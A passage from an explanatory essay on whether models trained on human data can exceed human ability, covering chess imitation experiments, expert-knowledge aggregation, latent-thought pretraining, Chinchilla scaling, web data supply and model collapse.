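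In an analysis of 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players' games, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time instead of 23%. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one serious mistake, which the vote removes if most other players would have avoided it.

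To explain why the 1500 model did not improve on its teachers, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. On this account, most 1500-rated players share the same weaknesses. As evidence, the researchers measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found less variety at each higher rating limit. This measure misses most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

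Another possible explanation is that a small network that plays without seeing the board can't play much above 1500, since all three models finished near that rating. A model trained on games by 2000-rated players would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved the answers of several language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on a reading comprehension test. They did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, so the result supports the mechanism but does not demonstrate transcendence. Voting token by token also suits prose less well than chess, because a move has one standard notation, while the same correct answer can be written in many ways, which splits its votes. A developer can avoid this by having the model produce many complete answers and taking the most common final result.

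### Other evidence on imitation

An older program had shown the same effect before the 2024 experiment. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, say they were inspired by Maia 1, a network of a different design that was trained on games by players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at around 1500. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives Maia 1's Lichess rating in fast games as 1487, which the program earned by playing on the site, not in a laboratory test against Stockfish.

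Imitation does less well when the people being imitated are stronger. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob et al., 2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million games by players of all levels, labelled with the players' ratings. In online games against people rated about 2500, roughly grandmaster level, a version that sampled its moves in the usual way performed at 2136. A version that always took the most likely move for a 2500-rated player performed at 2260. Removing the random errors helped, but the model still fell well short of the players it was imitating.

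A version of Allie that looked ahead performed at a rating of 2528 without any further data. Before each move it tried possible continuations, about 50 on average, and evaluated the resulting positions using what it had learned from the outcomes of human games. Strong players calculate before they move, and a network that answers in one pass apparently cannot reproduce all of that calculation by copying their moves. Looking ahead recovered the missing strength, but Allie still only matched the best players it had learned from. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, became far stronger than any human.

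Long tasks raise a further difficulty. The proofs about low-temperature sampling assume unlimited data that covers every situation. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, calculated how much data a learner needs when the teacher is noisy. They imagine an ideal expert whose action, at each of H steps, is replaced by a random one with probability η. To match the ideal expert from a fixed set of such demonstrations, a learner needs a number that grows roughly as

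(1 − η)^(−H)

The average number of demonstrations needed to get one without noise is one divided by the chance that a demonstration contains no noise. If each step has a 20% chance of noise, only about one in 1,000 demonstrations of a 31-step task is clean. Early mistakes also lead to situations that the ideal expert would never have met, so the data contain little information about the later steps of a perfect performance.

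The growth is much slower if the learner can attempt the task itself and ask the noisy expert what to do at each point. In experiments on adding 31 numbers and on school mathematics problems, Sriraman and colleagues found that this training clearly outperformed imitation of fixed demonstrations when the expert was noisy. A developer can query another model in this way, but not the people who wrote old web pages. Their result also sets a higher standard than transcendence, because a model can beat all its error-prone teachers and still fall far short of an ideal one.

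### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory from chess, where all the experts play the same game, to experts who write about different things, such as a chemist and a lawyer. It distinguishes skill denoising, in which voting removes errors; skill selection, in which the model draws on the right specialist for each question; and skill generalisation, in which the model answers questions that no single expert could.

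To test all three, Abreu and colleagues created a fictional world of people, places and other entities by copying the structure of a real database and replacing the names. A model could not have learned these facts anywhere else. They then trained language models on short paragraphs about this world, written by simulated experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones, and asked the models to complete facts.

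Denoising requires experts who cover the same topics and make independent errors. Abreu and colleagues gave each of 100 experts a random 20% of the facts and false beliefs about the rest. The trained model got over 80% of the facts right at temperature zero, but only about 20% at temperature 1. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the truth, while the other 80 hold many different false beliefs. The researchers guaranteed this variety by generating the errors at random, but real people often share a misconception.

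Selection can work even without a change of temperature, provided that people write more about what they know than about what they don't. Suppose a lawyer and a chemist are each right 95% of the time in their own field and 20% of the time in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. A model that copies these proportions exactly is right 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5% of the time in both fields. On a test with equal numbers of legal and chemical questions, each expert scores 57.5%. The model surpasses both because most of the text it learns from in each field was written by the expert in that field.

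For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence of this kind requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r_a is how well expert a does on a question, g_a is the share of the text on that question that expert a wrote, and E is the average over the test. On a given question, the better-informed expert must tend to write more. If the lawyer and the chemist each wrote mostly about the other's subject, the model would be right only 27.5% of the time.

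In the experiment on selection, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about other subjects.

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, had already described this mechanism and a weakness in it. A model answers questions about a subject like the people who write about it, so it answers like a hydrologist about water but also like an astrologer about astrology. When asked about the characteristics of Virgos in 2023, GPT-4 listed them.

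Generalisation proved much harder. Suppose one expert knows which country a woman was born in and another knows that country's capital. Neither can name the capital of the country where she was born, but a model that has learned from both might. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that some individual expert knew. The two-step facts were meant to teach the model a general method of joining facts, on the theory that with enough examples the method becomes simpler to learn than a list of the two-step facts themselves.

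On questions that combined the knowledge of two experts, the model was right 34% of the time, against 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. It knew nearly all the individual facts but usually failed to combine them. Rephrasing the facts in more varied ways raised accuracy to 37%, and early trials suggested that a larger model would help little. Writing out the intermediate step raised the score above 60%. Once the model has written the name of the country, one of the experts could have answered the remaining question, so the task becomes one of selection.

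Although this success is modest and comes from a simplified world, it contradicts the claim that a model can only return what some person already knew, since no expert in the experiment could answer those questions. But a person who had read both experts could have answered them easily.

### Errors and gaps that everyone shares

Imitation therefore does not limit a model to the level of the best individual it learned from. The model may still be limited to what the contributors know collectively. If they all hold the same false belief, a majority vote reproduces it, and the data contain no better-informed specialist for the model to follow. Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts. Abreu and colleagues leave "skill discovery" outside their framework.

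Even the weaker limit has an exception, because people record things they do not understand, as the doctors did in the bat farmer example. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the case of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars but never discovered the laws of planetary motion. The page concedes that current models seem "not quite there yet", and cites the orbit experiments. But a model could surpass Brahe without learning Newton's law, by accurately predicting where Mars will appear, which he could not do.

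Cunningham makes a similar argument about what he calls priors, the assumptions a learner uses to extend a pattern beyond its data. Research going back to the 1950s found that simple statistical formulas could beat clinical experts at judgements based on a few cues. A language model might also find patterns that the people who wrote its training data missed, but the user would have to ask in the right way. If asked "where will Venus be on June the 16th?", the model would probably give the answer a person would give, but if given an unfinished record of an observation on that date, it would probably predict what the observer saw.

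How much these effects matter depends on what counts as superhuman. Cunningham's easiest standard is that a model makes smaller errors than the average person, and the hardest is that it makes smaller errors than whoever is best on each question. Averaging and specialisation can meet every standard except the hardest, which requires a model to work out something that none of the people who wrote its training data could have said. In 2023, Cunningham could not find a clear example of a question that a language model answered reliably and no human could. AI systems have since made mathematical discoveries, but their training went beyond imitation, so we can't tell from those discoveries how far imitation alone would have taken them.

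## Thoughts that never reach the written record

Majority voting and specialisation can improve on what people wrote, but neither can use a thought that nobody recorded. The sceptic's third premise is that the record leaves out much of what people think.

Finished writing omits most of the work behind it. A mathematician may abandon six approaches to a problem before the seventh succeeds, and publish only the seventh. Her paper shows that the proof is correct, but not how she noticed that the other approaches were failing or why she thought of the one that worked. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the compressed result of a much longer thought process, and suggests that this may explain why language models need so much text to learn from.

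Some knowledge is hard to write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for things people know how to do but cannot easily explain. Benjamin Riley, a language-model critic quoted at length in *The Larger Language Mistake*, gives riding a bike, playing an instrument and solving a jigsaw puzzle as examples. People learn these mainly by doing them. Other thoughts may never take the form of words, so even someone who tried to write everything down would leave them out.

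Collecting more text of the same kind would not fill these gaps, because the new text would have them too. The gaps matter most for discovery, because finding something new usually means trying ideas that mostly fail, and people leave the failures out of what they write.

The written record does contain some of this material. Programmers ask for help with code that doesn't work, students post failed attempts at homework, and scientists describe dead ends in letters. But such writing covers some fields far better than others, and it includes only what somebody thought worth writing down.

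### Language and thought in the brain

Part of the evidence that people can think without language comes from severe aphasia, in which brain damage destroys much of a person's ability to use words and grammar. Some people with this condition can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and work out what another person believes (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024, *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*).

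Brain scans of healthy people are consistent with these cases. A network of areas in the left hemisphere responds whenever people understand or produce language, but it responds little when they do mathematics, solve logic problems or read computer code. Deaf children who grow up with little access to language can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some aspects of their reasoning develop late. Language can also be close to typical when reasoning is impaired, as in people with Williams syndrome, who have an intellectual disability. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither sufficient for thought nor necessary for any form of thought tested so far.

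Riley used this research to criticize language models in an essay for The Verge. Landymore's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says* quotes Riley's claim that the models only "emulate the communicative function of language" and do not reproduce the separate process of thinking. Riley thinks they can remix human knowledge but will stay "forever trapped in the vocabulary we've encoded in our data".

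This argument draws a conclusion about what a program can learn from text based on how the brain divides its work, and that conclusion doesn't follow. The part of a computer that runs the printer is separate from the part that calculates, yet a printout can reveal a great deal about the calculation. *The Larger Language Mistake* makes this objection to Riley and notes that even Fedorenko and colleagues write that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought. Fedorenko and colleagues also call language a powerful tool for passing on knowledge, and say that children without it miss a critical source of information about the world.

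Language models are also trained on more than what neuroscientists call language. Pretraining text includes mathematics and code, which people understand largely with brain areas outside the language network. In Anthropic's experiments on Claude, suppressing certain internal states impaired complex reasoning but left the model's writing fluent. This resembles the separation Fedorenko and colleagues describe in people, and it appeared in a model that had learned mostly from text.

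*The Larger Language Mistake* is less convincing about tacit knowledge. It argues that a sufficiently detailed description of riding a bike lets a reader infer what knowing how to ride involves. That may be true, but someone who has read every book on cycling will still fall off at the first attempt, because the description leaves out the fine adjustments of balance that a rider has to learn by riding.

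In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull disputes Fedorenko and colleagues' view that language is mainly for communication, arguing that it creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself. If Watumull is right, text is closer to thought than Riley supposes, and Riley's argument loses its main premise.

### What a text reveals about the thought behind it

How much a text reveals depends on what the reader wants to recover. Suppose someone thinks of a whole number from 1 to 8, with each equally likely, and writes down only whether it is even. Call the number Z and the written word X. Before reading, the uncertainty about Z is

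H(Z) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits

The word "even" leaves four possibilities (2, 4, 6 and 8), so the uncertainty that remains is

H(Z|X) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits

Only one of the thought's three bits reached the page, so no reader, not even a superintelligence, can expect to guess the number correctly more than one time in four. Reading what other people wrote about their own numbers doesn't help, because their choices have nothing to do with this one. The private-thoughts argument is correct about such cases. Much of what goes on in a person's head, such as an unspoken memory or a passing image, leaves no trace in any text.

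Suppose that many people privately apply the same rule to a number, and each writes down only the starting number and the result. One writes "4, 11", another "7, 17" and a third "10, 23". Nobody states the rule, but these three lines are enough to suggest doubling the number and adding three. Each further line makes other rules less likely. The rule is as private as the number from 1 to 8, but it affects everything these people write, so a reader can infer it from several lines together, though not from any single one.

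A reader who sees only the answers cannot tell whether a person doubled a number and added three, or added one and a half and then doubled, because both procedures give the same result for every number. The difference matters to a psychologist, but a model can be generally capable without identifying which of several equivalent methods a writer used, as long as it has methods that work.

Learning methods from results has its own limits. A learner may settle on a method that fits the texts but fails elsewhere, as the orbit model did when it predicted planets' orbits accurately without learning Newton's law. Some methods also have very little effect on the finished text. Many searches can end in the same proof, just as four numbers can all produce the word "even", so a published proof shows much more about how to check an argument than about how to look for one. Among general abilities, the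 sceptic's premise is most likely to hold for knowing where to search and when to give up.

### Training on inferred thoughts

Ruan and colleagues turned this way of looking at text into a training method. They treat the latent thought Z as a hidden variable that comes before the text X:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X|Z)

An ordinary language model learns only p(X), the probability of the text. Ruan and colleagues train theirs on the text together with the thoughts behind it, so it also learns to produce the thoughts. Since nobody has the real thoughts, they must first infer plausible ones from the text.

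The researchers started with 480 million tokens of web pages rich in mathematics and split each page into pieces of about eight sentences. For each piece, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the preceding text and had it write the missing background knowledge and reasoning steps. One passage on a statistical technique included an instruction to centre the data, and the model explained why uncentred data would give misleading results. It wrote about 1.1 billion tokens of such thoughts, more than twice the length of the original text.

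Next, they trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the text and the thoughts together, using special markers to keep the two apart. They placed each thought at random either before or after its piece of text. The model learned to generate a thought before writing from the first kind of example, and to infer the thought behind existing text from the second. Both kinds used the usual next-token loss.

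Ruan and colleagues compared this with other ways of using the same 480 million tokens, training every model on a total of 8 billion tokens. They tested the models on competition problems (MATH) and school word problems (GSM8K).

| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Synthetic paraphrases | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| 8 billion tokens of new text, no repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
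| Synthetic paraphrases with reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original text with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Adding thoughts to 480 million tokens raised scores more than supplying nearly 17 times as much human writing of the same kind, although Ruan and colleagues had expected the new text to be an upper bound.

However, GPT-4o-mini, which was much better at math than TinyLlama, supplied the thoughts. It also wrote the paraphrases, and asking it to include reasoning steps in them raised the MATH score from 11.1% to 19.4%. Some of the improvement is therefore probably distillation, where a weak model learns from a stronger one's output. The further rise to 25.4% is better evidence for treating thoughts as a hidden variable, because both methods used GPT-4o-mini. When Ruan and colleagues removed the pairing between each thought and its text, the score fell to 22.4%.

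They then ran separate experiments in which the model wrote its own thoughts. It first trained on thoughts by GPT-4o-mini for another 240 million tokens of text, so it did not start from nothing. After that, the model wrote four candidate thoughts for each piece of a new body of text and gave each candidate a weight:

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z|X)

The numerator of a thought's weight is high if the thought is plausible and makes the text that follows easy to predict. The denominator is the probability that the model would propose the thought after seeing that text, so dividing by it lowers the weight of thoughts the model proposes too readily. If one candidate has a weight of 0.02 and the other three have 0.005 each, the program picks the first 57% of the time. A fresh copy of the base model then trained on the text with the selected thoughts and wrote better thoughts for the same text, which were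 used to train the next copy.

Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and then levelled off, though with fine-tuning on practice problems they rose again in the fourth. The models beat others that had trained for just as long on the original text alone. Choosing among eight candidates worked better than choosing among fewer. GPT-4o-mini was used only at the start, so distillation cannot easily explain the improvement from one round to the next. But scores on the school word problems fell over the rounds unless the model had been trained on similar ones, perhaps because so much mathematical text had made it worse at understanding ordinary language.

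It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from thoughts it made up. A thought Ẑ inferred from the text alone cannot contain more information about the writer's real thought than the text itself does:

I(Z; Ẑ) ≤ I(Z; X)

This rule, the data processing inequality, applies to the amount of information, not the effort needed to use it. In "17 × 24 = 408", the answer follows from the question. Inserting "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68" before the answer adds no information, but it replaces one hard prediction with several easier ones. Inferred thoughts can help in the same way even if no writer ever had them. Ruan and colleagues select them by how predictable they make the text, not by whether they match what the writer thought.

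Later work has extended the idea beyond small amounts of mathematical text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) added generated thoughts in training runs of up to 100 billion tokens and found consistent gains across model sizes, especially on reasoning tasks. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) inserted 32 inferred explanations into each document in a 200-million-token set of general web text and trained a small model on the result. They estimated that a model trained without the explanations would need 1.8 times as much real text to predict new web pages equally well. When they used 32 paraphrases of each document instead of explanations, the figure was 1.48.

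Kim and colleagues also used a stronger model to write the explanations, and they tested whether distillation explained the benefit. If it did, a more capable student should have gained less, because it had less to learn from the teacher. But a student five times larger gained more, which is evidence against distillation as the whole explanation, though the larger student was still smaller than its teacher.

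*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) added a step that rewards useful thoughts. A teacher model first inserted thoughts into ordinary training text, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 learned to imitate them. Llama then read the beginning of a passage, wrote a thought of its own and predicted what came next. A language model acting as judge compared the prediction with the real continuation and gave a reward of 1 or 0. In this step, the human text served mainly to check thoughts that the model had generated itself. After a final stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model averaged 38% on five reasoning tests, compared with 12% for a version that went straight to that final stage.

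### Recording what people leave out

Another response to the gaps is to record more of what people think and do. Psychologists have long asked people to say their thoughts aloud while working on a problem. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a map of the combinations the player had tried. The model coded nearly 5,000 attempts in less than two hours and cost $74, while coding them by hand would have taken about 816 hours.

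The maps include the wrong turns that a list of answers omits. People tried more combinations when they failed than when they succeeded, and they mentioned an intermediate goal, such as making an 8 and a 3, in only 9% of attempts. Players who thought aloud took about 125 seconds per problem, compared with 118 for a silent group. They solved 49% of the problems and the silent group solved 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking did not greatly change how people reasoned.

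Even so, the recordings captured only part of the players' thinking. A program reminded quiet players to keep talking, but in nearly a fifth of the attempts they said nothing relevant to the problem. However, *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) found that adding people's spoken thoughts to a record of their choices led to different models of how they decided, and to better predictions.

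Recordings also let researchers compare inferred thoughts with real ones. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks by ten students solving chemistry problems. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the next remark. Where a student had said only "Two atoms", the model began to lay out the whole problem and its solution. Its remarks were longer and more coherent than the students' own, and giving it more information about the problem made this difference larger. It also greatly overestimated the students, who got about 36% of the steps right. When given the fullest information, the model put their average chance of success at 83%.

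Borchers and colleagues attribute this to training data full of polished, expert solutions, as we would expect if the private-thoughts argument were right. But their prompts were deliberately simple, and developers fine-tune such models to give clear and helpful answers, so a model might show more confusion if someone asked for it or trained it on real recordings. The result also concerns only the imitation of a struggling student. Although the thoughts GPT-4.1 supplied matched the students' own thinking poorly, they were often a better way to solve the problem.

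A video of an expert performing a physical skill shows things the expert could not put into words, but it doesn't directly show grip force or what the expert was attending to. Some researchers infer part of this missing information, much as Ruan and colleagues infer thoughts from text. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) describes LAPA, a method that learns hidden actions from unlabeled videos, and CLAP, which connects what a video shows to the movements of a robot's own body. Screen recordings of office work or programming could also capture abandoned drafts and failed attempts, though not why the person abandoned them.

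Brain recordings come closest to capturing private thought directly. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) used electrodes placed in the brains of people with severe paralysis to decode sentences they silently imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The method requires brain surgery. If much of mathematical and causal reasoning takes place outside language, as the work on aphasia suggests, even a perfect transcript of inner speech would leave it out.

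### Whether a machine needs human thoughts

All these efforts assume that human thoughts are useful to a machine, but a machine may not need them where it can find its own methods. AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player without seeing any human games or any record of what players were thinking. Even a model trained on text may use different methods from the ones people describe, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds two numbers.

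A machine does not have to reason in words either. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) cites work that decoded intermediate reasoning steps from the internal states of ordinary language models that had not been trained to reason internally. *The Latent Space* describes models designed to do more of their reasoning internally, including Ouro, which passes its internal states through the same layers several times before it produces a token. The fact that much human thought is non-verbal is therefore no reason to think that language models cannot reason, since they do not compute in words even though they are trained on them.

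Definitions of AGI and superintelligence like DeepMind's concern what a system can do, so a program that outperforms every expert would meet them whether or not it thought as the experts do. Some critics would say that a machine that reaches the right answer by its own method still isn't thinking. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, criticises a Nature commentary for declaring that AGI has arrived because models behave intelligently across many fields. Whether behaviour is enough for intelligence is a real philosophical question, but the answer doesn't affect whether a system meets these definitions.

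A machine needs some way to tell a good method from a bad one. A chess program learns which moves work by playing out the game, and a model that writes code can run the code to see whether it works. Reinforcement learning can most easily replace missing human thoughts in such fields, because failed attempts do little harm and the results are clear. A model that advises on a difficult negotiation cannot repeat it a million times to see which approach succeeds, so it depends much more on what experienced negotiators know, including what they have never written down.

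## The supply and quality of human data

A model that cannot check its own attempts has to learn from people, who have written a limited amount of text. Developers have enlarged their training sets along with their models, so a shortage of text could hold back pretraining even if all the other sceptical objections are wrong.

### How loss falls with model size and data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the final cross-entropy loss with the formula

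L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of the text. The second term is the penalty for using a finite model, and the third is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. A larger model reduces only the second term, and more text reduces only the third.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed that the original constants fitted the results poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

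L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

with the loss in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. Doubling the text cuts the data penalty by 22%. Halving the penalty takes between six and seven times as much text.

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to read less. The loss is lowest when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two exponents are nearly the same, so the best use of a budget makes the two penalties nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that this similarity also keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant. Besiroglu and colleagues put that ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer with a hundred times the computing power should therefore train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

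Hoffmann and colleagues tested this against Gopher, an earlier model that had many parameters for the amount of text it read. They spent about the same computing power on Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. The corrected formula gives these values:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Model penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
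|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

By the same formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens could not get its loss below 1.949, because adding parameters does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited data.

### The stock of public text

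Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, used Google's index to estimate that the searchable web has about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Their full calculation, which allowed for uncertainty in each number, gave a median of 510 trillion. They judged only 10% to 40% of this good enough to train on, but counted that part several times because training on the same text more than once can improve a model. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

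The largest training sets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate gives 10 × 2.4⁴, or about 330 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues therefore gave 2028 as their median forecast for when a training run would use the whole stock, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Overtraining, which means training a model on far more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends, would bring the date forward by about a year. Many developers overtrain small models because they are cheaper to run. The smallest Llama 3 model, for example, was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

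At the end of 2026, the forecast is hard to check because frontier developers rarely publish the size of their training sets. Training compute gives a rough indication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If all of that had gone into compute-optimal pretraining, the run would have used about 41 trillion tokens. Under the forecast, the stock runs out when a training run reaches about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times as many. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a hundredfold increase would take just under three years. The forecast of 2028 therefore still looks reasonable, at least for text of ordinary quality.

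Good text is running short sooner. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. It also argues that progress in 2025 kept its overall pace because new techniques such as reinforcement learning made up for the shortage.

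The formula suggests that a model trained on the whole stock would have little left to gain from more text. With 300 trillion tokens and a correspondingly large model, the two penalties would add up to about 0.02 nats, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. But this estimate extrapolates to hundreds of times more text than any model used to fit the formula was trained on. The loss is also an average that rare skills hardly affect, so a model could be very close to the minimum and still lack many abilities that people would pay for.

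### Getting more from the same text

Developers can also train on the same text repeatedly, though each repetition tends to help less. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, noted that the text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold. To simulate a future with plenty of computing power but little text, they trained models on only 200 million tokens. With the usual training method, too many repetitions made the models worse at predicting new text, because they began to memorise the training text. Larger models didn't solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

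Two changes helped models learn more from the same amount of text. The first was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorising by keeping parameters small. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The second was training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Kim and colleagues estimated that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two changes together. In further training on mathematical text, averaged models trained on repeated passes over 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion.

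Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added another technique, which hides random words in the text while the model learns to predict the next word. They estimated that it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. They also found that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues becomes inaccurate when text is scarce. The formula implies that a shortage of text harms large models no more than small ones, but in their experiments the harm increased with model size. This is a problem for developers who hope to keep improving models by making them larger.

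All these experiments used small models, and a fivefold saving measured on 200 million tokens might shrink with trillions. But the experiments show that the usual training methods waste data. Developers had little reason to fix this while fresh text was plentiful.

### What children hear and see

Children learn to talk from far less language than a language model is trained on. Several news reports made this comparison in August 2026, including *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). They drew on MIT Technology Review's interviews with researchers rather than on a single new study. One of those researchers, the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank, said that toddlers begin to produce impressive sentences after hearing roughly 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2 trained on 30 million words would be "a nonsense generator".

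A token is about 0.8 of an English word, so the smaller Olmo 3 model was pretrained on the equivalent of 4.7 trillion words. That is between 160,000 and 470,000 times as many as the toddler heard. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) put the difference at four or five orders of magnitude. The difference has grown since then because training sets have grown.

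Much of the text a model is trained on teaches it things no toddler knows, such as contract law and programming, so it is fairer to ask how much text a model needs to match a toddler's command of language. Frank's remark is about GPT-2, a 2019 model trained with methods that Kim and colleagues found make poor use of scarce text. *A Neural Network Was Trained on Recordings of a Thousand Days of Infants' Language Environment* (Kuznetsova-Fantoni, November 2026, in Russian) reports that the network's vocabulary grew at about the same pace as real children's. Vocabulary is only one part of language, but this result suggests that learning it does not require an internet-sized training set.

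Frank's 2023 paper lists several possible reasons why children can learn from so few words. They may start with some knowledge of concepts, they see and touch what people are talking about, and they talk with people who respond to them. If innate knowledge is the main reason, evolution did part of the training, and the comparison of word counts leaves that part out.

The second reason is the basis of an argument that Yann LeCun has made in talks and interviews since 2024. He assumes that a large language model reads 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumes that the two optic nerves together carry about 20 million bytes a second:

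16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

By these figures, the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data as the model, nearly all of it visual. LeCun concludes that text alone is too narrow a source of data for human-level intelligence.

The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. The figure for the optic nerves is based on about two million fibres carrying ten bytes a second each. If each fibre carries one byte a second, and the model is trained on 15 trillion tokens of four bytes each, roughly as much as the Llama 3 models were, the child receives less than twice as much data as the model. Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives over a billion bytes by LeCun's count and learns almost nothing from them, while a page of a physics textbook can teach far more in a few thousand bytes. Children born blind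 learn to speak and reason, so vision cannot be essential to general intelligence, although touch and movement may partly substitute for it.

If LeCun is right, developers could respond by training on video. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens of text, and its video to about 1,350 trillion. They thought this was too little to prevent a shortage of data. If training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, it would delay the shortage by less than two years.

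### Synthetic data and model collapse

Models can write much faster than people. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024. At that rate, they would produce 36.5 trillion words a year, which is on the scale of all the high-quality text in the largest public archive of the web. It is uncertain whether a model can learn anything useful from this text.

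Training a model on another model's output can lead to model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines this as performing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. Suppose that one of 1,000 documents mentions a rare disease. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a second model trained only on the new documents will never learn that the disease exists, and neither will any later model in the chain. If the disease survives the first round, it may disappear in the next. Rare topics tend to disappear before common ones, so the text becomes steadily more uniform.

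*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes three sources of error. Chance affects which data are sampled, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution exactly, and training may not find the best approximation the model can represent. Each generation of models inherits the previous generation's errors and adds its own.

In the best-known demonstration, published in Nature in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new data set of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In a second version, they kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, and the models deteriorated only slightly.

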